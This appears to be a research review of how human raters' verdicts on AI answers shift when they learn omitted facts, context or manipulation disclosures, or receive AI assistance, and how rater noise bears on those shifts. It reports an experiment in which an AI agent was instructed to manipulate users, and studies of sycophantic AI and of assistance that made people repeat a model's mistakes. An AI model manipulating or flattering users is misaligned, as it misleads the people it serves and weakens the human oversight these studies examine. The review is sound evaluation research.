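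After seven to ten messages, participants rated their agreement with five statements about the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. They then learned that the agent had been instructed to manipulate them and what its goal was, and rated the advice again. During the conversation, 238 participants had seen warnings that named the agent's tactics and possible motives. The other 250 learned about the manipulation only at the end.

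| Statement | Not warned: before and after | Warned: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| It was well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| It was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| It could help with my situation | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

In the group without warnings, the average rating for accuracy fell from the agreeing side of the scale to just below its midpoint of 4. The changes averaged −0.98 with a standard deviation of 1.31, so at least 36% of the group must have changed their rating, though not necessarily their verdict. Smith and colleagues could calculate the flip rate from the individual ratings.

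That would still not be quite the rate we are looking for, because the participants learned why the agent had given the advice, not what it had left out. A bad motive is a reason to doubt advice, but it does not show which statements are wrong. The researchers would also have needed to work out how accurate each conversation was before they could separate corrective flips from harmful ones.

The size of the change is also hard to interpret. Participants had just heard that researchers told the AI agent to manipulate them, so they could guess that the researchers expected lower ratings. No group rated the advice again without being told this, so we don't know how much the ratings would have changed anyway.

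Even after both groups knew about the manipulation, people who had received warnings rated the advice 3.15 for accuracy, while the others rated it 3.93. One explanation is that people who have already called advice accurate are reluctant to fully revise their judgment. But the warnings had also pointed out individual manipulative phrases, and people who saw them may have steered the conversation differently, so the timing of the disclosure was not the only difference between the groups.

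In the group without warnings, people's agreement that the advice was accurate fell by 0.98 points, but their intention to act on it fell by only 0.61. A study that measures perceived accuracy may therefore report more flips than one that measures intention to follow the advice, even with the same people and the same fact.

General warnings seem to lower ratings less than revealing a particular agent's motive does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with an AI system that tended to agree with users and flatter them. Some saw a label that disclosed this tendency and its possible impact. They rated the quality of the responses 0.14 standard deviations lower than people who saw no label, and the label had little effect on how much the advice influenced them. When Smith and colleagues revealed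 the motive, the accuracy rating fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but a general warning that AI answers can be misleading doesn't tell raters what is wrong with the answer they are judging.

Information that doesn't change an answer's quality can still change its rating. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research in which people preferred AI-written answers, but less strongly once they learned who had written them. In another study, people rated identical texts much more highly when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI". Researchers who reveal a missing fact should therefore check that people are responding to what the fact shows about the answer, not just to being reminded that AI wrote it.

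### Adding context about the user

In an earlier experiment, from late 2024, Malaviya and colleagues tested facts about the person asking. They presented the context for each question as a series of follow-up questions and answers. For the coffee question, one of them could be "Do you have hypertension?", answered "Yes". AI models wrote about nine of these pairs for each question. The researchers showed people a sample of the follow-up questions, and 76% were considered important by most raters.

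Raters then compared pairs of answers from different AI models in one of three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters saw any context. In the second, only the raters did. In the third, both did. For each condition and each of three pairs of models, three people judged each of 100 examples, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

The second condition is the most relevant here because the raters received information about the user that the models did not have when they answered. The table shows how often the majority of raters preferred each model. The remaining cases were ties.

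| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

The ranking changed for two of the three pairs, but only when the models had also used the context to write their answers. When only the raters saw the context, they preferred the same model as before in every pair. The reversal in the last column may just mean that some models use context better, so it is not evidence that context changes people's opinion of an existing answer.

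Context affected AI judges more than human raters. When the judges but not the answering models received it, the judges' preferred model changed in all three pairs. For instance, they preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the context, but GPT-4o to Gemini by 54% to 46% with it. Researchers who substitute AI judges for people might therefore overestimate how often context changes human verdicts.

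Context also seemed to make people agree more, although the evidence is weak. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of raters who chose the most popular verdict. When only the raters had context, this share rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, from 66–71% to 71–75%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Agreement was low even with context, since three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. The only significant increase among people was 8.7 points, for Claude and Llama, when the models had context too.

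Raters with context also cited style, length or tone less often, by about five to seven percentage points, and content more often. This may be because they knew more about what the user needed. But they also had to check both answers against every follow-up item before choosing, and a checklist might make people pay more attention to content even if its items were not very informative.

Each rater saw only one condition, so the totals only set limits on the flip rate. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the totals are almost the same whether or not raters saw the context, which is consistent with any flip rate from about 2% to 100%. For Claude and Llama, at least 14% of the majority verdicts must have differed, mostly because there were more ties. That minimum includes differences we would expect just from asking three new people.

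A separate problem is that the nine details were revealed together, so even asking the same raters twice would not show which details changed their verdicts. Suppose the nine details together flipped 27% of verdicts. The user's high blood pressure might account for all of those flips, or each detail might flip a different 3%. The details might also flip verdicts only in combination. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to show single details to some randomly chosen raters and combinations to others.

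### Hiding doubtful parts of an answer

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, took the opposite approach and removed content from answers. They asked 148 employees of their company, IBM, to imagine they were journalists and read four short ChatGPT biographies of people they had hardly heard of. In these biographies, 43% of the facts were wrong. Some groups read the original text, and others read it with either the wrong or the correct parts highlighted. For the remaining groups, the researchers replaced the wrong parts with "[..]" or with vaguer statements, such as "another country" in place of "Paris".

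| Version | Trust in the AI system | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| Wrong parts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| Correct parts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| Wrong parts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| Wrong parts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 |

All three ratings use a scale from 1 to 5. People trusted the AI system significantly more when the wrong parts were missing or vague than when they were visible, and rated the answers as more correct. This was reasonable because the answers really were more correct. The experiment does not show that people would be equally satisfied if someone removed true and important facts.

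Readers of the shortened biographies could see from the "[..]" marks that something was missing. They gave the lowest average score for completeness, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding the doubtful parts maintained the perceived quality of the answers. This conclusion is too strong, because a real difference of 0.4 points could easily go undetected with only about 30 people in each group.

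The researchers suggest that people gave similar ratings because they didn't know the subjects of the biographies, and might have rated the answers lower if they had known that something critical was missing. Participants could have checked, because each biography linked to the person's Wikipedia page. Those who saw the "[..]" marks opened the page for 59% of the biographies, about as often as those who read the original text (58%), so the marks don't seem to have made them more curious about the gaps.

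Highlighting an answer's errors is closer to revealing a fact, since readers saw the original answer together with new information about it. They rated its correctness 2.78 on average, compared with 3.15 for readers who saw the original alone, but this difference was not significant either. When they judged whether a separate statement about the person was correct, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 78% for readers of the original. That difference could also be chance, but there is no sign that the highlights helped.

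With a small change, this design could measure how raters respond when they learn of an omission. The researchers would remove a true and important sentence instead of a false one, ask raters for a verdict on the answer, then restore the sentence and ask again. A comparison group would see a trivial sentence restored instead.

### How close each study comes

| Study | Information added | Measure | Result | Distance from the exact question |
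|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Whether the purchased item met the requirement | Share of buyers who returned it | 64% with the immediate-feedback chatbot, 23% with the hindsight chatbot | Same people, one fact, two decisions. Only buyers could flip, the advice was often false, and there was no comparison group |
| Smith and colleagues | The agent's hidden aim and its instructions to manipulate | Agreement that the advice was accurate, from 1 to 7 | Average fell from 4.91 to 3.93 without earlier warnings | Same people and same advice, but averages only, and the information was about motive |
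| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | A general warning about flattery and its impact | Perceived quality of the responses | 0.14 standard deviations lower | Separate groups, and nothing about the particular answer |
| Malaviya and colleagues | About nine details about the user | Preferred answer out of two | Same favourite in all three pairs when only the raters had context | Separate groups, many facts at once, and an extra checking task |
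| Do and Geyer | Highlights on the wrong parts, or their removal | Trust in the AI system, from 1 to 5 | 3.22 for the original, 3.23 with highlights, 3.87 with removal | Separate groups, and the missing content was false |

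## What raters do when an AI supplies evidence or advice

Raters sometimes work with an AI assistant, which can give them evidence, a verdict or both. For the coffee answer, the assistant could show the rater the finding about severe hypertension and let them decide whether the answer should have mentioned it, or it could just label the answer inaccurate. Either might change the rater's mind, but the rater learns what the answer left out only if the assistant shows the finding.

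Raters should weigh an assistant's verdict by its track record. If an assistant is right 60% of the time, its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4) and shouldn't flip anyone who is more than 60% confident. If it is right 88% of the time, the ratio is about 7. Both figures assume that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the rater's and equally common in both directions. A fact can be decisive even if the assistant that found it is usually wrong, as long as the rater can confirm and understand it.

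Assistants often explain their verdicts, and the explanations may also omit facts. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the DeepMind study of fact-checking, includes a sample check of a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The verdict is "Accurate", and the explanation gives figures of 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries and 40 mg for an adult's daily requirement. But one of the quotations listed underneath, which someone who reads only the explanation will miss, gives a usual range of 5 to 50 mg. At the bottom of that range, 100 grams would supply an eighth of the daily requirement.

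### Quotations, explanations and verdicts in fact-checking

The DeepMind researchers used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. Crowd workers without AI help matched it 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote matched it 80.6% of the time, although an appendix gives 84.7% for the same round. An AI fact-checker that could search the web scored 87.7%.

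The AI fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where this was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowd's majority vote. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

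The researchers then tested which kind of help would improve human judgments of the 280 difficult sentences. They divided crowd workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows individual accuracy for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
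|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus an explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper does not report the 45%, but it follows from the other figures. A chart caption gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the split by AI verdict is consistent with 67.3%.

Quotations helped when the AI verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI fact-checker sometimes found a useful passage but misread it. Search results without selected quotations barely helped (68.7%), even though raters spent the most time on them. Raters who saw opposing explanations for "Accurate" and "Inaccurate", a simple form of debate, scored 64.9%, which was not significantly different from the score for working alone.

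Adding an explanation and verdicts made raters more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers call the second effect over-reliance. They also found over-reliance when they showed raters the overall verdict with a confidence score. Showing the verdict alone seemed to have a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant.

Raters went along with an AI fact-checker's wrong verdicts despite several warnings that it could be mistaken and an offer to double their pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Their trust may have been more reasonable than it looks, because the fact-checker was right 88% of the time overall and raters couldn't easily tell that they were seeing the sentences that were hardest for it.

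In a later round with the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1% without assistance, up from 67.3%, but fell to 70.0% when raters were shown everything, including the confidence score. Experienced raters may have learned to find the quoted evidence themselves.

The study's best overall accuracy was 91.3%, when raters with quotations judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest. Practice may also explain part of the difference from the comparison figure of 89.3%, which came from the first round, when the unassisted raters had less experience. In the later round, the figures were 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

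Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also compared evidence with explanations. Participants checked details that an AI model had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of these details were wrong. Each participant had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted detail, or an AI-written explanation. The paragraphs saved time and led to about the same accuracy as the full article, while people with explanations missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so this was a harsh test of explanations.

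Another weakness is that the system chose the paragraphs for sharing words with the extracted detail. A passage that refutes a claim often repeats its wording, but a passage containing a fact the claim leaves out may not. For example, a search for "coffee" and "antioxidants" might never find the hypertension study.

### Help that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues reported a much broader test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive AI messages, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe plan and choosing the better of two replies. Three people judged each item without help, three with one form of AI assistance and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's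 answer.

Both forms of assistance gave raters conclusions more than evidence. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers.

Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether people could still correct the AI's mistakes, so they defined two measures:

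opportunity = share of items that the committee gets right and the model gets wrong

risk = share of items that the committee gets wrong and the model gets right

Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would be right 78.0% of the time (65.3% + 12.7%). None of the automatic methods the researchers tested for choosing between them came consistently close to 78.0%.

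| Assistance | Committee accuracy, all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but assisted committees corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. With Sonnet's help, the share of items on which they corrected the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini. A developer who looked only at average accuracy might keep using either assistant without noticing that people had become worse at catching unsafe plans.

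In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters choose between two nearly identical replies. Reply A ends by asking whether the effects resemble what the user saw in a movie. Reply B instead has a general introduction and conclusion. The person who had the original conversation preferred A, but the raters couldn't see the earlier messages, which may have mentioned the movie.

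All three unassisted raters chose A, each with 50% confidence. Sonnet's argument against A was that the question about a movie seemed out of place without earlier context. Gemini's filled-in answers stated that the user had not mentioned a movie, that A contained an invented or irrelevant reference, and that B was better. All six assisted raters chose B, two of them with complete confidence. The earlier messages might have shown whether the movie question was relevant, but the assistants treated their absence as a flaw in the reply. Shi and colleagues picked this item because assistance had reversed the result, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. They also caution that disagreeing with the original user doesn't prove the raters reasoned badly.

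Offering several answers did little to encourage independent thought. On two of the datasets, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another option was right, only 11% and 16% of the raters who picked an option chose the right one, even though they couldn't see which was Sonnet's top choice. Gemini's method was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

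Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and don't establish what effect the assistance had. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The models also had web search when they answered some of the factual questions themselves, but not when they assisted raters. That may help explain why committee accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's help.

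### Research after seeing the AI's answer

One possible solution is to give people time to find evidence themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The AI models were right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that the AI was right most of the time.

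In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so at least 16% of their answers must have flipped. They were still less accurate than the model alone. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion. These arguments didn't significantly change overall accuracy, but they helped when the model's original answer was wrong.

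People also corrected some of the model's errors by questioning it. The researchers examined 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong but participants answered correctly after talking with it. In 40 of these, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. In another 20, however, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation.

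The second experiment comes closer to adding a fact after a verdict. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded the probability that each answer was right at three points:

1. before seeing any AI output
2. after reading an answer and explanation from GPT-4
3. after about 20 minutes of online research, without AI tools

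Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to research. These didn't improve accuracy, which averaged 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Most of its answers were right, so on average research still moved people towards the truth. The conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes participants who became more confident in a wrong answer. One found nothing that specifically disputed the answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

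That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose a rater is 75% confident in the AI's answer, and research exposes 30% of wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. If the rater finds no problem, their confidence should rise to 81%. But when research exposes a wrong answer, their confidence should fall by much more. A calibrated rater's average confidence in the wrong answers would therefore fall, but in this experiment it rose.

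Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the online evidence about those 12 may have been misleading or hard to understand. The experiment also had no large group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Ten people did so in a small side study and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. With so few people, this is only a hint that seeing the AI's answer first makes people's judgments more alike.

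An omitted fact may therefore have less effect on someone who has already read a confident AI answer than on someone who hasn't. A person who looks for that fact may also stop after finding support for one of the answer's claims. Someone checking the coffee answer could confirm that coffee contains antioxidants, feel reassured and never search for its risks.

### Verdicts with quotations in court cases

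The results are more encouraging when the AI is usually right and people can quickly check its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debt cases from Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued, made because the other side didn't respond. Court lawyers there have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In 188 cases where the court had granted the request, the researchers found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused.

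Sixty-six law students received training and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student checked seven requirements in each of 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. For each part of a requirement, the assistant gave a verdict, a short explanation and quotations or tables from the case file, with links to the original pages. For example, if the question was whether the company had stated the date of the last payment, the student could read the sentence that gave the date.

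Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, on average across the seven requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The improvement was largest for facts buried in long documents. Accuracy on whether the last payment was documented and recent enough rose from 78% to 88%. The assistant alone scored 87% on that requirement, and it was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided on their own.

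The students saw verdicts and explanations, which had caused over-reliance in the DeepMind study, but they still did better. The AI's higher accuracy probably explains much of this. The court assistant was right on 87% to 98% of the requirements, while DeepMind's AI was right on 60.5% of the difficult sentences. The quotations also came from a case file of about 55 pages, so students could check them without having to consider what else might be on the internet.

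A quotation can't show that a document is missing from a file. One requirement was that the file prove every sale of the debt from one company to the next. Six cases failed this requirement, and students caught half of these failures whether or not they had the assistant. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but this part of the court's task resembles looking for an omission in an AI answer.

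### How many of these changes are flips

All these studies except the experiments by Recchia and colleagues compared different groups of people, so their results only set limits on the flip rate. The last two columns of the table give these limits for changes between right and wrong verdicts. Where a study reports separate results for items the AI got right and items it got wrong, the limits combine the two.

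| Help | Accuracy without → with help | Minimum changed | Maximum changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Complementarity*: quotations | 67.3% → 73.3% | 6% | 59% |
| *Human-AI Complementarity*: quotations, explanation and verdicts | 67.3% → 69.8% | 15% | 63% |
| Shi and colleagues: possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 10% | 46% |
| Shi and colleagues: smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 13% | 42% |
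| Worledge and colleagues: date of last payment | 78% → 88% | 10% | 34% |
| Worledge and colleagues: valid sworn statement | 97% → 99% | 2% | 4% |

The verdicts in Shi and colleagues' study came from committees, and the true flip rate could exceed their maximum because some tasks had more than two possible answers. Their limits on the rate also assume that the groups were comparable, which the researchers can't guarantee.

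In the DeepMind study, adding an explanation and verdicts to the quotations raised the minimum share of flipped verdicts from 6% to 15%, but left raters less accurate than quotations alone did. Of every 100 verdicts by raters, at least nine would have been corrective flips and at least six harmful ones. Quotations alone could have improved accuracy without causing any harmful flips, although the figures don't prove this.

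The quotations in the DeepMind study are the closest of these to an omitted fact, but the share of judgments they flipped could be anywhere from 6% to 59%. That range covers the combined effect of several quotations on judgments of unusually difficult sentences, and raters without AI help could have found the same passages online. The true minimum could also be below 6%, because different groups of raters would differ somewhat by chance.

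The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues could provide a flip rate, because they recorded each person's probabilities before and after the research and have published their data. Counting how often a person's preferred answer changed between the second and third judgments would show how often 20 minutes of research flips a verdict when the rater has already seen the AI's answer and chooses which facts to look for.

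## How much raters disagree with each other and with themselves

Some of the freelancers who spent 20 minutes on research would probably have changed a few answers even if they had learned nothing. People misread things, get tired, or hesitate between two verdicts and choose differently the next time. Suppose a rater who approves or rejects AI answers mistakenly gives the opposite of their considered opinion on a random 10% of verdicts. Two verdicts on the same answer will differ when exactly one is a mistake, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A researcher who revealed a useless fact between the two verdicts would therefore record a flip rate of 18%.

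The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change without any relevant new information. A flip rate of 20% could mean a lot or almost nothing depending on the noise floor, which researchers seldom measure. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

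### Asking the same people twice

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included deciding whether a post was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. The workers repeated their first label 74.2% of the time, which puts the noise floor at about 26%. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless workers can't explain the result. The 26% figure is probably too high for ordinary texts, because the researchers picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

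The best recent figure for how often raters agree with themselves about AI answers comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. A model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 had written both answers, one with access to notes about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

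Missing information about the user can't explain these changes, because the rater was the user. But the sample is small. Even if we ignore that the same ten people made all the choices, the true rate of unchanged choices could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. The 32% that changed also includes switches to "about the same", which some researchers wouldn't count as flips.

Other judgments of AI answers are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality, though, and a one-point change still counts as a flip if it crosses the cut-off for approval. The noise floor used to correct a flip rate therefore has to be measured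 with the same task, scale and cut-off.

### Why people contradict themselves

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for AI answers. They found 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

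The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from opinion polling for answers people give when they have no real opinion but have to state one. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For instance, someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced in one reading and evasive in the other. Only four cases looked like confusion or careless reading. These are the researchers' interpretations of a small set of extreme cases, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary ratings.

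Constructed preferences make the effect of omitted facts especially hard to measure. A rater might think mostly about the benefits of coffee on Monday and mostly about the risks on Thursday, and so flip their judgment without learning anything new. A researcher who had mentioned a risk on Thursday would have wrongly attributed the flip to that fact.

Ratings can still be useful when the noise floor is high. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak but usable preference for A. That person's choices in two contexts picked at random would still differ 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time.

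### Inconsistency can look like disagreement

In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, two different workers gave different labels 33.3% of the time. Much of this disagreement may come from inconsistency rather than differences of opinion. Suppose two raters would each approve a certain answer 85% of the time. If each judged it twice, they would contradict themselves 25.5% of the time, and they would disagree with each other just as often, even though their views are identical.

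If one rater approves an answer with probability a and the other with probability b, and their verdicts are independent, then:

disagreement between them = their average self-disagreement + (a − b)²

Only the last term reflects a difference between the two people. A similar formula holds for three or more labels. The crowd workers' self-disagreement was 25.8%, which could account for about three-quarters of the 33.3%. Real differences between people would account for the other 7.5 points. If one rater knows about coffee and severe hypertension and another doesn't, the resulting disagreement is part of the 7.5 points.

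Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree about a given text by comparing how often raters agree with each other and with themselves. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, the text is probably a matter of opinion. If they also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. But when two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, these categories did not explain the agreement rates. The two researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other, so the failure may be due more to their categories than to the idea.

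### Correcting a flip rate for noise

Let u be the share of verdicts that the fact would change if nobody ever slipped, r the noise floor and f the flip rate that researchers observe. With two possible verdicts, they will record a flip in two situations. Either the fact changes the verdict and noise doesn't change it back, or the fact has no effect and noise changes the verdict:

f = u(1 − r) + (1 − u)r

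Solving for u gives the correction:

u = (f − r) ÷ (1 − 2r)

If 30% of verdicts flip and the noise floor is 18%, the underlying flip rate is (0.30 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.18), or about 19%. Subtracting the noise floor from 30% would give only 12%, which is too low because noise also hides some real flips. For example, a rater convinced by the fact may repeat the old verdict by mistake.

| Noise floor | Underlying rate if 30% of verdicts flip |
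|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 18% | 19% |
| 26% | 8% |
| 30% | 0% |

Correcting for a noise floor as high as the crowd workers' 26% removes most of a seemingly alarming flip rate. The correction also magnifies sampling error. If researchers collected 500 independent verdicts with the fact and 500 without it, the estimate of 19% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 26%.

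The formula assumes that noise is independent of the fact's effect and equally likely to change any verdict. One reason this may fail is that raters who remember their first verdict may repeat it out of habit. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the interval between judgments grew. Suppose researchers reveal a fact five minutes after the first verdict, when the noise floor is only 5%. A flip rate of 30% then implies an underlying rate of 28%. If they used the 26% from a two-week retest instead, they would report 8%. The comparison group therefore needs the same interval as the group that learns the fact. Even then, some raters whom the fact would otherwise have swayed could repeat their first verdict from memory, and the correction can't recover those flips.

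Raters may also read differently the second time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) repeats an old warning that retests lead to carelessness, distraction and fatigue. People given a new fact might read more carefully than people asked to judge the same answer again for no obvious reason. The correction would then remove too much, unless the comparison group also received a new fact, but a trivial one.

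A bigger problem is that the omitted fact and rater noise probably flip many of the same uncertain verdicts. Suppose half of the verdicts are so firm that neither can change them, and the uncertain half has a noise floor of 36%, which makes the overall noise floor 18%. If 30% of all verdicts flip, then 60% of the uncertain half flip. Applying the formula to that half gives an underlying rate of 86%, or 43% of all verdicts. Applying it to all verdicts at once gives 19%. Researchers should correct firm and uncertain verdicts separately.

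Studies should also measure reversals separately for approvals and rejections. Suppose raters would approve 80% of answers on reflection but slip on 10% of verdicts. On a second reading, with nothing added, they would reverse 12% of their approvals and 35% of their rejections, because rejections are rarer and a larger share of them are slips. A study that follows only approvals would therefore overestimate the noise if it used the overall reversal rate of 18%.

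Raters' slips may also favour one verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful requests to AI systems were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If ratings of AI answers show the same pattern, inconsistent raters will push verdicts towards approval, and averaging more raters won't remove that bias.

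### Whether more information would end the disagreement

A missing fact is only one possible cause of disagreement between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data (such as ambiguous wording), the task (such as unclear instructions), and the annotators, who differ in background and preferences and also make mistakes. Giving all raters the same facts should reduce disagreement that arises because they know different things.

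In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on whether one sentence follows from the other, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If disagreement were only noise around one right answer, the ratings should form a single hump. For most pairs, no other curve did clearly better than a single hump. For some of the others, a curve with two or more humps better predicted ratings that the researchers had set aside, so different groups of people seem to have read the same sentences differently. The disagreements persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the raters saw.

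That result concerns single sentences, and the added context was not chosen to settle the dispute. In the Japanese fact-checking study, where a passage did settle it, new annotators confirmed 94% of the labels. When Malaviya and colleagues had raters choose between whole AI answers, agreement rose by only about three to five points when the raters learned about the user.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain the small effect. It analysed two large collections of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded their likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

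| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Most of the remaining causes were questions about refusals, such as whether an AI system should have declined a request or how it should have worded its refusal.

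Some disputes are matters of taste, such as whether a recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" is charming, and no missing fact will settle them. A fact could help when raters disagree because the user's request is unclear or because some of them overlooked an error. These two causes cover at most 34% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 46% in HelpSteer2, or about 13% and 11% of all pairs. A fact about the user's expertise could also help with disputes over technical complexity, and including those raises the shares of all pairs to about 17% and 13%. So facts might resolve a substantial minority of the disputes, but probably not most of them.

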